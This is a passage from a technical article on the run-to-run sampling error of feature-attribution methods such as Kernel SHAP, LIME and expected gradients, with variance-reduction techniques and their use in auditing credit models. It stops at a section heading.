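| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. The score for credit amount varied by 0.070, which suggests a standard error of roughly 0.03. The medians of the first four features span only 0.017, so their order is mostly due to chance. Existing credit lines scored about 0.004 in at least three runs but 0.084 in another, and someone who saw only that run would have taken them for a main reason.

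For the median German Credit applicant, by contrast, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. A low average error rate for a dataset does little to help the few people whose explanations are as unstable as Alice's.

### More background records, and the K-means shortcut

Adding background records reduces disagreement, but slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%, although sixteen times as many records should make the standard error four times smaller.

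For the small datasets, the researchers could remove background noise by using every training record as background. On Diabetes, where the program also evaluated every coalition, disagreement fell to 0% after rounding. On German Credit, the top three features still changed in about 9–13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Because the background was fixed, those changes must come from the sampled coalitions.

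The computation needed for each explanation grows in proportion to the number of background records. Evaluating 1,024 coalitions takes about 100,000 model outputs with 100 records and 1.6 million with 1,600. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), a Kernel SHAP explanation that used 60,000 outputs of a random forest chosen for speed took about 2.5 seconds. At that rate, explaining the 9,000 test borrowers five times each would take about two days with 100 background records and five weeks with 1,600. Splitting the work across machines would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

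A common way to reduce computation is to replace the background data with a few summary records. K-means clustering does this by grouping similar records and representing each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations with 100 such centres hardly changed between runs. If stability between runs were the only criterion, K-means would have been the best of the four sampling methods they tried.

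It was also often the furthest from the explanation computed with the full training set. On Give Me Some Credit, its average Euclidean distance from that explanation was 0.026 to 0.051, about three to eight times the distance for random sampling. With the decision tree, the top-three set differed from the full-background set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random sampling and 16% for CTE. (The neural-network comparisons are less reliable, since the model's own output differed slightly between the sampled and full-background runs.)

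The K-means scores may be valid, but they estimate a different quantity from scores relative to the lender's actual applicants, because a cluster centre need not match any real borrower. The program estimates this quantity very consistently, but a small standard error doesn't show that it is the right quantity for an audit meant to report scores relative to actual applicants.

### SHAP and LIME with the background held fixed

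SHAP looks much steadier in other recent tests. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from 12 features of US census records, then repeatedly explained its predictions for 120 people. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order of features and 0 means no relation. For both methods, the median overlap between the top three features in each run was 100%.

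The difference from Give Me Some Credit probably comes largely from what the reruns varied. Patel's runs drew new coalitions but appear to have kept the same 40 background records. They therefore measured coalition noise, which is small when a program evaluates 1,500 of 4,096 coalitions. A second auditor using a different 40 records would add background noise, with a standard error about 1.6 times as large as with 100 records.

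Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 records from each of four tabular datasets. On the two datasets about diabetes and customers who leave a company, SHAP returned virtually identical scores every time. Conti and colleagues attribute this to the large number of samples. They also used one background dataset for SHAP and LIME, which left almost no randomness in a program that covers nearly all coalitions. SHAP's scores did vary between runs on the heart-disease and mobile-phone data. On all four datasets, LIME's top features were usually harder to tell apart than SHAP's.

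Rerun noise also provides a baseline for judging the effect of other changes. Patel mainly asked whether grouping ages into bands changes the score for age. The change in score exceeded the rerun noise for all six ways of forming the bands with Kernel SHAP, but for only two with LIME. In the other four cases, an auditor who compared one LIME run before the grouping with one after it could not have told the effect from noise.

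In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP, LIME, BayesLIME (a version of LIME that reports its own uncertainty) and CXPlain (which trains a second model to produce the explanations) 100 times each on records from a diabetes dataset with eight features. The average standard deviation of a score was 0.011 for Kernel SHAP, 0.014 for LIME, 0.031 for BayesLIME and 0.048 for CXPlain.

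The rankings differed more sharply. On a scale where 1 means that all 100 runs gave the same ranking, Kernel SHAP scored 0.94, LIME 0.84, CXPlain 0.45 and BayesLIME 0.14. The order of the methods changed on a synthetic dataset with 100 features, where CXPlain scored 0.93 and LIME 0.43. Kernel SHAP's standard deviation on that dataset was about $3\times10^{45}$, evidently because of a numerical failure, so its result there is not evidence about sampling noise.

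Madaan and colleagues also found that about 69% of the diabetes records had LIME rankings that barely changed between runs, while most of the rest had clearly unstable ones, so an average over the whole dataset describes neither group well. Features with large scores were about as noisy in absolute terms as features with small ones, so a large score is usually more precise relative to its size.

### Medical records with many fields, text and images

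Most of these datasets have fewer than 20 features. Hwang and colleagues also tried a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, limiting each explanation to ten. The leading feature differed in 34–38% of run pairs and the top-three set in 78–84%. Two runs typically shared only about five of their ten features, regardless of order.

Text has the same problem, since every word or word fragment is a feature. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained the output of BERT, an early language model, on 500 restaurant reviews with five seeds each. They removed a word by replacing it with a fixed padding token, so there was no background sample and all the noise came from the sampled coalitions or orderings.

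| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| Sampled orderings, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 coalitions, a budget that earlier papers often used, two runs shared about one of their top five words. With 8,000, more than one of the five still differed. Agreement was lower for longer texts and had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens. BERT is tiny by current standards, and evaluating each coalition takes more compute on a larger model.

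The table also shows that measuring only the size of the changes can be misleading. With 25 coalitions, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero, although the rankings were almost unrelated. Yang and colleagues found only a weak link between the mean squared difference and the similarity of the rankings across their settings.

For images, the user can set the number of features by choosing how to divide the picture. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated LIME runs on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, with the patches kept the same and the altered copies redrawn. Quickshift and SLIC, two standard algorithms that group similar neighbouring pixels, gave average rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.79. A plain grid of 16 squares gave 0.975, and boxes drawn around the printed text gave 0.93. Finer divisions were less stable, and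 using more altered copies improved every method.

Coarse patches are more stable partly because they locate the evidence less precisely. A grid of 16 squares can show that the model relies on the top left corner, but not whether it relies on the logo or the reference number there. This matters for this dataset because many documents carry identification codes that give away their type. In a check of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC patches, the code made the top five in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The text boxes were both more stable than SLIC patches and better at exposing the shortcut, so an auditor doesn't always have to choose between stability and finding shortcuts.

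### Gradient methods

Integrated gradients with evenly spaced points give the same scores on every rerun, so the relevant measurement is the integration error. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 points per path on four families of language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 points. Qwen converged more slowly, and the researchers used 1,000 points. Both 500 and 1,000 are well above the usual 20 to 300.

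Reported rank changes for integrated gradients can come from differences between trained models rather than from sampling. In the gene-expression test by Michiels and colleagues, a gene's rank typically varied by about 10 percentile points between models trained with different seeds.

None of these studies reran expected gradients, so their rates of rank change can't simply be carried over to that method.

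## Cutting the error from sampled baselines and paths

An auditor computing expected gradients can spend a fixed budget of gradient evaluations on more baselines or on more points per path. Suppose the program draws $M$ baselines and then $K$ random points on the path from each, for a total of $N = MK$ gradients. Averaging $K$ points divides the within-path part of the variance by $K$, and averaging over $M$ baselines divides both parts by $M$:

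$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(V_B + \frac{V_W}{K}\right) = \frac{K\,V_B + V_W}{N}$$

Here $V_B$ and $V_W$ are the between-baseline and within-path variances from the earlier decomposition. The within-path part is the same for any $K$, because the program always averages over $N$ random path points. The between-baseline part grows with $K$, because extra points on one path give no information about other baselines, so using one point per baseline gives the lowest variance.

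In the product model $x_1x_2$ from earlier, the input is $(2,1)$ and each baseline coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For feature 1, the variance between baselines, $V_B$, is 0.297, and the average variance along the path, $V_W$, is 0.104. With 100 gradients, the standard error is 0.063 with one path point per baseline and 0.175 with ten. Reaching 0.063 with ten points per baseline would take about 770 gradients.

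Captum's GradientShap already works this way. When Erion and colleagues used expected gradients to train image models, they took only one draw per image. That was enough because the errors averaged out over many training examples. In the score for one loan applicant, errors can average out only over the draws made for that applicant.

The formula assumes that obtaining baselines takes no compute, which is nearly true for records in a table. If each baseline takes as much compute as $c$ gradients, the best $K$ is roughly $\sqrt{c\,V_W/V_B}$. In the product example, a baseline would have to take as much compute as about six gradients before two points per path beat one.

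Michiels and colleagues describe another exception in their causal version of expected gradients, which bends the path to follow known causal relations among the features. The method estimates the path's direction from the difference between neighbouring points. If the points are too far apart, the estimated direction is wrong, and extra baselines don't correct it. With the same amount of computation, their many-baseline version matched the true causal effects less well than the version with one baseline and more path steps. Ordinary expected gradients don't have this problem because the direction of a straight path is known exactly.

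### Placing the path points

With a single baseline, all the noise comes from the path. For baseline $(0,0)$, a draw for feature 1 is $2\alpha$ and the exact score is 1. As before, 20 random positions give a standard error of 0.13, and 20 evenly spaced ones give a fixed error of 0.05. Moving each evenly spaced point to the middle of its interval (0.025, 0.075 and so on) removes the fixed error, because the gradient changes linearly here and the errors on the two sides of each midpoint cancel. When the gradient curves smoothly, the midpoint error falls as $1/K^2$.

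Some programs space the points unevenly. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates them where the model's output changes fastest, and proposes a variant of integrated gradients that gives this region extra weight. The uneven spacing helped that variant but made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients. With uneven spacing, the program must weight each gradient by the width of its interval, or it will estimate a different quantity.

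Stratified sampling keeps the even coverage and puts some randomness back. The program divides the path into $K$ equal intervals and draws one random point in each:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{k-1+U_k}{K}, \qquad U_k \sim U(0,1)$$

Each point gives an unbiased estimate for its own interval, so the average is unbiased for the whole path. If a draw changes along the path with slope $a$, its variance within an interval of width $1/K$ is $a^2/(12K^2)$. Averaging $K$ of them gives

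$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{a^2}{12K^3}$$

With $a=2$ and $K=20$, the standard error is 0.0065, a twentieth of the figure for independent points. Midpoints would be more accurate here, but their error is the same in every run, so an auditor can't estimate it by running the program again, as they can with stratified points.

Another approach is to pair each random position $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$. *Variance Reduction Methods* credits Hammersley and Morton with introducing such antithetic pairs in 1956. If one point gives too high a value, its partner tends to give too low a value. The variance of a sum, as Reisinger, in *Stochastic Simulation*, writes it, is

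$$\mathrm{Var}(A+A') = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(A') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,A')$$

so a negative covariance lowers the total. In the single-baseline example, $2\alpha$ and $2(1-\alpha)$ always average exactly 1, and the noise disappears. But if the gradient peaks halfway along the path and is symmetric about that point, both members of a pair give the same value and the second gradient is wasted.

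With many baselines, pairing can do harm. Two points on the same path use two gradients on one baseline, so the variance is

$$\frac{2V_B + (1+\rho)\,V_W}{N}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two path errors. Even with perfect cancellation ($\rho=-1$), pairing beats independent draws only if $V_W$ is larger than $V_B$. The program can avoid this cost by using a different baseline for each member of the pair, or by giving each baseline one stratified position. The table compares these options for feature 1, always with 100 gradients.

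| Scheme | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 baselines, ten random points on each path | 0.175 |
| 10 baselines, ten midpoints on each path | 0.172 |
| 50 baselines, $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ on the same path | 0.077 |
| 100 baselines, one random point each | 0.063 |
| 100 baselines, $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ on different paths | 0.060 |
| 100 baselines, one stratified point each | 0.060 |
| Each of the four possible baselines 25 times, random points | 0.032 |
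| Each of the four possible baselines 25 times, stratified points | 0.0013 |

Better path points alone reduce the error by only 6%, from 0.063 to 0.060. The large gains come in the last two rows, where the program uses each possible baseline equally often instead of leaving the counts to chance. This fits the observation in the textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* that the greatest gains come from exploiting specific features of a problem.

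A real population has far more than four possible baselines, but an auditor can still balance the sample. A lender could sort past applicants into ten equal bands by the model's output and draw ten applicants from each. This should help because, by completeness, balancing the baseline outputs also makes the total of the scores vary less. It may reduce the variation in individual scores much less if applicants with similar outputs received them for different reasons. If the audit defines its scores relative to 100 fixed records, using each record equally often eliminates the between-baseline noise.

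### Low-discrepancy draws

Stratifying several dimensions quickly becomes impractical because the number of cells multiplies with each dimension. Low-discrepancy sequences cover a multi-dimensional space evenly without needing a point in every cell. In one dimension, such a sequence might begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, with each new point falling in one of the largest remaining gaps. A program can stop or continue after any number of draws, whereas stratifying requires choosing that number in advance.

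For smooth functions, the error of these sequences shrinks at nearly $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for independent draws. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Software* (2021) reports cases with one hundredth of the error in the same computing time. The sequences are deterministic, so plain reruns give identical results and can't be used to estimate the error. Randomised versions solve this, for example by shifting all the points by the same random amount and wrapping around at the edges. As *Population Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2020) explains, each point is then uniformly distributed on its own, which keeps the average unbiased. An auditor can repeat the calculation with several independent shifts and use the spread of the results as a measure of error.

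The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. *Computational Investigation of Low-Discrepancy Sequences in Simulation Algorithms for Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives an error bound proportional to $(\log N)^d/N$. A loan model with 16 fields and a path position has $d = 17$. With 1,000 points, the expression is then about $10^{11}$, too large to be a useful guarantee. The same paper notes that several experiments still found the sequences very effective in high dimensions. Whether they reduce error in attribution therefore has to be tested on the model at hand.

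*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a low-discrepancy sequence, the Sobol sequence, to choose which parts of an image to mask. It compares the resulting ranking of image regions with a ranking from 10,000 model evaluations. The Sobol rankings settled consistently faster than those of RISE, which masks at random. But the two methods also compute scores from the model's outputs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the Sobol sequence.

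Low-discrepancy sequences are also hard to use for expected gradients when the baselines are real records. Each point in the sequence is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and there is no natural way to turn it into a loan applicant with a plausible combination of income, savings and debts. Using the sequence only for the path position is simple, but the table shows that this reduces the error very little when most of the noise comes from the baselines.

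### Compressing the background sample

A better approach for real records is to choose a small set that represents the whole population well. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) call their method "compress then explain" (CTE) in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. This is the method that Hwang and colleagues compared with random sampling on the credit data.

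The method first needs a measure of similarity between two records $a$ and $b$. Baniecki and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{2d}$$

This equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The program then compares a candidate subset with the full data by their maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X,X')} + \overline{k(Z,Z')} - 2\,\overline{k(X,Z)}$$

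The bars denote averages over pairs of records, with $X$ and $X'$ from the full data and $Z$ and $Z'$ from the subset. The discrepancy is zero if the two sets have the same distribution, and rises if the subset over-represents some kinds of record or leaves others out. The kernel thinning algorithm searches for a subset with a small discrepancy by repeatedly splitting the data into balanced halves, then swapping records to improve the result. In these experiments it kept about $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ records. The explainer then uses this subset as its background sample.

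Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in a coalition's value $v(S)$ is at most the discrepancy times a bound on the model's output. The proof treats each data set as a smoothed distribution and covers the worst case, so this error bound can't replace an error bar on a particular score. It does explain why reducing the discrepancy should help. Expected gradients also average over background records, so they should benefit similarly.

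The researchers repeated each experiment 33 times and compared the scores with those computed from the full validation set. For expected gradients, compression reduced the average error by 35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 21% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For Kernel SHAP on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, compression reduced the error by 39% and halved the variation in error between repeats.

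The reported overall gain is two to three times fewer samples for the same accuracy. As a rough check, the square-root rule implies that ordinary random sampling needs about 2.8 times as many records to cut the error by 40%, and 2.4 times as many to cut it by 35%. The 21% cut on CIFAR-10 would take only 1.6 times as many, so the gain there looks smaller than the reported range.

Compression takes little computing time. Reducing 20,000 records to 128 took less than a second on a laptop, while Kernel SHAP explanations for about 9,000 records with 128 background records took 30 minutes. Large image and text data sets took longer to compress, at 5 to 10 seconds for 25,000 to 50,000 items. For these, the researchers compressed the model's internal representations, because raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs are similar.

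Categorical fields such as "purpose of loan" can be a problem for compression, as Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge, because their values have no obvious distances between them. Compression also reduces noise without settling close rankings, as the figures for Give Me Some Credit showed. And the records in a compressed subset are no longer independent draws, so an auditor can't compute the standard error by dividing their spread by $\sqrt{n}$. Instead, the auditor has to repeat the compression with different seeds and compare the scores, which measures the error relative to the full data set the subsets come from.

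Compression could also make audits harder to manipulate. A company that can choose any random background sample can try seeds until one gives a convenient explanation. If the auditor prescribes the compression method and seed in advance, it is much harder for the company to do this.

### Reusing draws to compare two models

Auditors often want to know whether a score changed, for instance after a lender retrained its model to rely less on postcode. Drawing fresh baselines for each version adds two lots of noise to the comparison. It is usually much better to use the same baselines and path positions for both versions and average the differences, a technique called common random numbers. With $n$ draws, the variance of the estimated change is

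$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_A) + \mathrm{Var}(G_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_A,G_B)}{n}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are single draws for the old and new versions. With separate draws the covariance is zero. With shared draws it is usually positive, because a baseline that gives a high score for one version tends to give a high score for the other.

Suppose the new version is $1.1\,x_1x_2$, which raises the true score of feature 1 from 1.125 to 1.2375. With 100 separate draws for each version, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.094, nearly as large as the true change of 0.1125. Using the same 100 draws for both versions reduces the standard error to 0.0063. Separate draws would need about 220 times as many gradients to reach the same precision.

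This example makes sharing draws look more useful than it usually is, because the two versions differ only by a constant factor. If the two versions' estimates have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, sharing draws multiplies the variance of their difference by $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.9, the same precision therefore takes a tenth as many gradients. Sharing may gain almost nothing when the two models work in quite different ways, and in the unusual case of a negative correlation it makes the comparison less precise.

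Sharing also leaves the error in each separate score unchanged. An unrepresentative sample of baselines can make both scores too high by similar amounts and still give an accurate estimate of the change between them. An auditor who reports both scores and the change needs a standard error for each of the three.

The safest way to share draws is to save the list of baselines and path positions and reuse it. Setting a seed can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Captum, for example, draws its path positions with NumPy's random number generator, so they could still change if only PyTorch's seed is fixed.

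### Random baselines on a single path

Path-sampled integrated gradients, the method of Kamalov and colleagues, seems to offer lower variance at no extra cost. It starts from one baseline $x'$ and draws further baselines at random from the straight line between $x'$ and the input:

$$b_s = x' + s(x-x')$$

For uniform draws, $s$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The method averages the integrated-gradients scores over these baselines.

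The proof that this average needs no random sampling takes three steps. First, the path from $b_s$ to the input is simply the last part of the original path, from position $s$ to position 1. Writing $g_i(\alpha)$ for the gradient with respect to feature $i$ at position $\alpha$ on the original path, the score for baseline $b_s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b_s) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_s^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

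Second, the gradient at position $\alpha$ enters this integral only if the baseline lies before it, that is, if $s\le\alpha$. Third, averaging over $s$ therefore multiplies the gradient at $\alpha$ by the probability that $s\le\alpha$. For uniform draws that probability is $\alpha$ itself, so

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

A program can evaluate this single integral at evenly spaced points, using the same amount of compute as ordinary integrated gradients. The result is correct and useful because it replaces random draws with a deterministic calculation.

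Kamalov and colleagues derive their threefold cut in variance by assuming that noise in the gradient is independent from point to point along the path. With weights $w(\alpha)$, the resulting variance in the score is proportional to $\int_0^1 w(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$. Ordinary integrated gradients has a constant weight of 1, so the integral is 1. For the path-sampled version, it is $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. They added artificial independent noise to the gradients of three simple functions, ran 1,000 trials on each, and found variance ratios of 0.336, 0.334 and 0.339. These trials confirm the arithmetic but give no evidence that gradients in real networks behave like independent noise.

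More importantly, the lower-variance scores estimate a different quantity. For a linear model, as noted earlier, every score halves while the noise falls only to $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, of its former size, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. Dividing ordinary integrated gradients scores by two would reduce the variance even more, to a quarter, without making the scores any more precise relative to their size.

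For other models, the effect on relative precision depends on where along the path the gradient is large.

| Gradient along the path | Score, relative to integrated gradients | Noise, relative to integrated gradients | Change in noise-to-score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.58 | 15% higher |
| Rises steadily from zero | 0.67 | 0.58 | 13% lower |
| Falls steadily to zero | 0.33 | 0.58 | 73% higher |

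The second row describes the product model with baseline $(0,0)$, where the method does improve relative precision. The third row resembles a confident classifier whose output levels off before the path reaches the input. The table also shows that the method can change a ranking. If two features had equal integrated-gradients scores, but the first had a falling gradient and the second a rising one, their new scores would be in a ratio of one to two.

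Completeness also changes, because the scores now sum to the output for the input minus the average output along the path. For a linear model, this is half the original total. Lower variance is not a reason to choose that comparison, though an auditor may have another reason to want it.

### Averaging baselines or averaging paths

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tests whether it is better to average over baselines or over paths. The experiments explained image classifiers using baselines of random Gaussian noise, with each value limited to the valid pixel range. They covered three image collections (ImageNet, Oxford Pets and Flowers-102) and two types of neural network.

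One version used a single noise baseline and 100 steps along a straight path. Another averaged 16 such baselines, again with 100 steps each. A third kept one noise baseline and averaged 16 different paths from it, using stick-breaking path integration. In that method each feature moves from its baseline value to its final value on its own random schedule. For each feature $i$, the program breaks a stick of length 1 into $L$ random pieces $u_{i,1},\dots,u_{i,L}$, one for each step. After $k$ steps the feature has reached

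$$b_i + (x_i-b_i)\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{i,j}$$

With this study's settings, a few large pieces usually make up most of the stick, so most of a feature's change happens in a few jumps. The paths therefore resemble the random orderings used for Shapley values, in which each feature changes in a single jump.

The researchers judged the scores with several tests. The deletion test averages the model's probability for the correct class as it removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, so a lower figure is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a higher figure is better. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of about 5% of the pixel values and checks whether the sum of their scores predicts the drop in the model's output. The figures are averages over the six combinations of image collection and network.

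| Method | Gradients per image | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 baseline, straight path | 101 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| 1 baseline, 16 stick-breaking paths | 1,616 | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 |
| 16 baselines, straight paths | 1,616 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

With equal compute, 16 baselines did better than 16 paths on all three measures. Kavak and Wachinger ran 48 paired tests of this comparison across all nine of the study's measures. Multiple baselines did better in 40 tests, multiple paths did better in one, and there was no clear difference in the other seven. This result is expected if most of the noise comes from the baseline, because averaging more paths from one baseline does not reduce $V_B$.

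The budget formula suggests that even 16 baselines may be too few when the budget is 1,600 gradients. In the product example, 16 baselines with exact path integrals give a standard error of 0.136, while 1,600 baselines with one random point each give 0.016. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test one point per baseline with Gaussian baselines. They tried 9 stick-breaking paths of 11 steps each, which takes 108 gradients. These paths beat the single straight path on deletion (0.114) and insertion (0.398) but did worse on faithfulness correlation (0.052).

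They also tested baselines from image-generating networks, one of which needed 200 evaluations of the generator per baseline. That much computation per baseline would normally be a reason to use more points per path. But a single noise baseline, which takes almost no computation to produce, did about as well or better on these three measures.

These figures measure the quality of the explanations, and none of them is a standard error. Less noise could well improve a faithfulness correlation, but so could a more suitable baseline. The tests replace deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which may favour noise centred on mid-grey over an all-black baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline have no sampling error, yet they scored only 0.264 on deletion and 0.024 on faithfulness correlation. To find the standard error of the 16-baseline scores, an auditor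 would have to explain the same image repeatedly with fresh noise.

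## Cutting the error in Shapley value estimates

Once an auditor has fixed the background records, the remaining noise in a Shapley value comes from which coalitions the program evaluates. Each evaluation of a coalition takes one model output per background record. Compressing the background sample therefore reduces the computation per evaluation, while the methods below improve accuracy for a given number of evaluations.

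### Sampling orderings

The simplest method draws random orderings of the features and averages the change in output when each feature joins. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains how to do this with fewer evaluations. The method starts with no features, adds them one at a time and evaluates the coalition at each step. The value after one feature joins is also the value before the next one joins, so an ordering of $d$ features takes $d+1$ evaluations. With 16 features, that makes 17 evaluations instead of 32, and SHAP's default of 2,080 evaluations would cover 122 orderings.

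The average is unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many runs. If a feature's contribution varies between orderings with a standard deviation of $s$, 122 orderings give a standard error of about $0.09s$.

### Kernel SHAP as a regression

Kernel SHAP draws separate coalitions instead of whole orderings, with probabilities proportional to the weights $\pi(s)$ given earlier. It then finds the scores whose sums come closest to the coalition values:

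$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\phi_i - v(S_j)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

Here $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sampled coalitions, and the constraint is completeness.

Solving this regression requires knowing how often each pair of features appears together. Kernel SHAP estimates these frequencies from its own sample, although they can be calculated exactly from the sampling rule. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) built a version that uses the exact frequencies and proved that it is unbiased. They could prove only that the original converges to the right answer as the sample grows.

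On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original Kernel SHAP to reach the same accuracy. The reason is easiest to see with an additive model, in which each feature adds the same amount to every coalition. The original fits the sampled values of such a model perfectly, so it returns the exact scores once it has enough different coalitions. The unbiased version combines the exact frequencies at which features appear together with values from a sample in which they appeared together slightly more or less often, and this mismatch adds noise. In 250 runs on one census record, nearly all of the original's error was variance rather than bias.

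### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Antithetic pairs, which can reduce the noise from path points, also work for orderings and coalitions. If two draws have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2(1+r)}{2}$$

The average of two independent draws ($r=0$) has variance $s^2/2$, so for the same amount of computation, a pair helps only if its correlation $r$ is negative. A correlation of −0.5 halves the variance to $s^2/4$, and −0.9 cuts it to $s^2/20$. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to $0.75s^2$, 50% higher than with independent draws.

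The natural partner for a sampled ordering is its reverse. A feature that joined late in the original joins early in the reverse, and the coalitions formed are the complements of the original ones. The reverse of a uniformly random ordering is also uniformly random, so the average stays unbiased.

If a model outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, the last feature to join gets the whole 1, so each feature's Shapley value is $1/3$. No feature can be last in both an ordering and its reverse, so the correlation between a feature's scores in the two orderings is $r=-0.5$. This halves the variance compared with using two independent orderings. If features interact only in pairs, a single ordering and its reverse give exact scores, because each interaction is credited once to each of its two features.

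But reversal can also increase the variance. Suppose a lender's rule outputs 1 when at least two of three warning signs are present. The middle feature in the ordering gets a score of 1, and reversing the ordering leaves it in the middle. Both orderings give identical scores, so $r=1$ and the variance is twice that from two independent orderings.

Covert and Lee applied the same idea to Kernel SHAP by pairing every sampled coalition with its complement. Without pairing, Kernel SHAP needed 12.7 times as many samples on census data, 7.4 times on bank marketing, 13.7 times on German credit and 2.5 times on breast cancer data, an average of about nine times as many.

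Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works so well. They split the value of a coalition $S$ into an odd part, which changes sign when the complement $S^c$ takes the place of $S$, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

For the product model $x_1x_2$ with the four equally likely baselines used earlier, the split is as follows.

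| Features present | Value | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −0.875 | 1.125 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both | 2 | 0.875 | 1.125 |

In the odd column, feature 1 adds 1.125, its Shapley value, whether it joins first or second. In the even column, it adds −0.375 if it joins first and 0.375 if it joins second, so its average contribution is zero. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the even part never affects a Shapley value. It only adds noise, and pairing separates it out of the regression. The even part of the two-out-of-three rule is a constant, so pairing has no such noise to remove there.

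Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired Kernel SHAP is exact when features interact at most in pairs. With more complex interactions, pairing may not help. The two-out-of-three rule is a counterexample to Covert and Lee's statement that pairing always makes individual scores more precise in their unbiased version. If the rule's output is −1 or 1, a coalition and its complement give the same estimate, so pairing doubles the variance. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for pairing to reduce the error of its own sampling method. Cases where pairing doesn't reduce error seem to be uncommon in practice. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues with 10,000 evaluations, unpaired sampling did worse than paired sampling on every dataset.

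### Spreading the orderings

Mitchell and colleagues looked for larger sets of orderings that cover the possibilities evenly. One of their methods measures the similarity of two orderings $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ with the Mallows kernel:

$$K(\sigma,\sigma')=\exp\!\left(-\lambda\, n_{\text{dis}}\Big/\tbinom{d}{2}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{dis}}$ is the number of feature pairs that the two orderings put in opposite order, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly similarity falls. The program builds its set one ordering at a time. It draws several random candidates and keeps the one that is least similar, on average, to those already in the set. In theory the error then falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Comparing candidates takes computing time that grows with $n^2$, but no model evaluations.

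Another of their methods represents orderings as points on a sphere and chooses points that are well spread out, for example at right angles to each other. The starting position is random, so every ordering is equally likely and the average stays unbiased. In tests on tabular and image models, the new methods had lower error than existing ones with the same number of evaluations.

Spreading can add to pairing, as the two-out-of-three rule shows. The orderings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 put each feature in the middle exactly once, so together they give the exact scores. In general, placing each feature in each position equally often removes the variance that comes from coalition size, but not the variance that comes from which features are present. With 16 features, one full set of rotations takes 272 evaluations, so the method doesn't suit very small budgets.

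### Correcting with a simple surrogate
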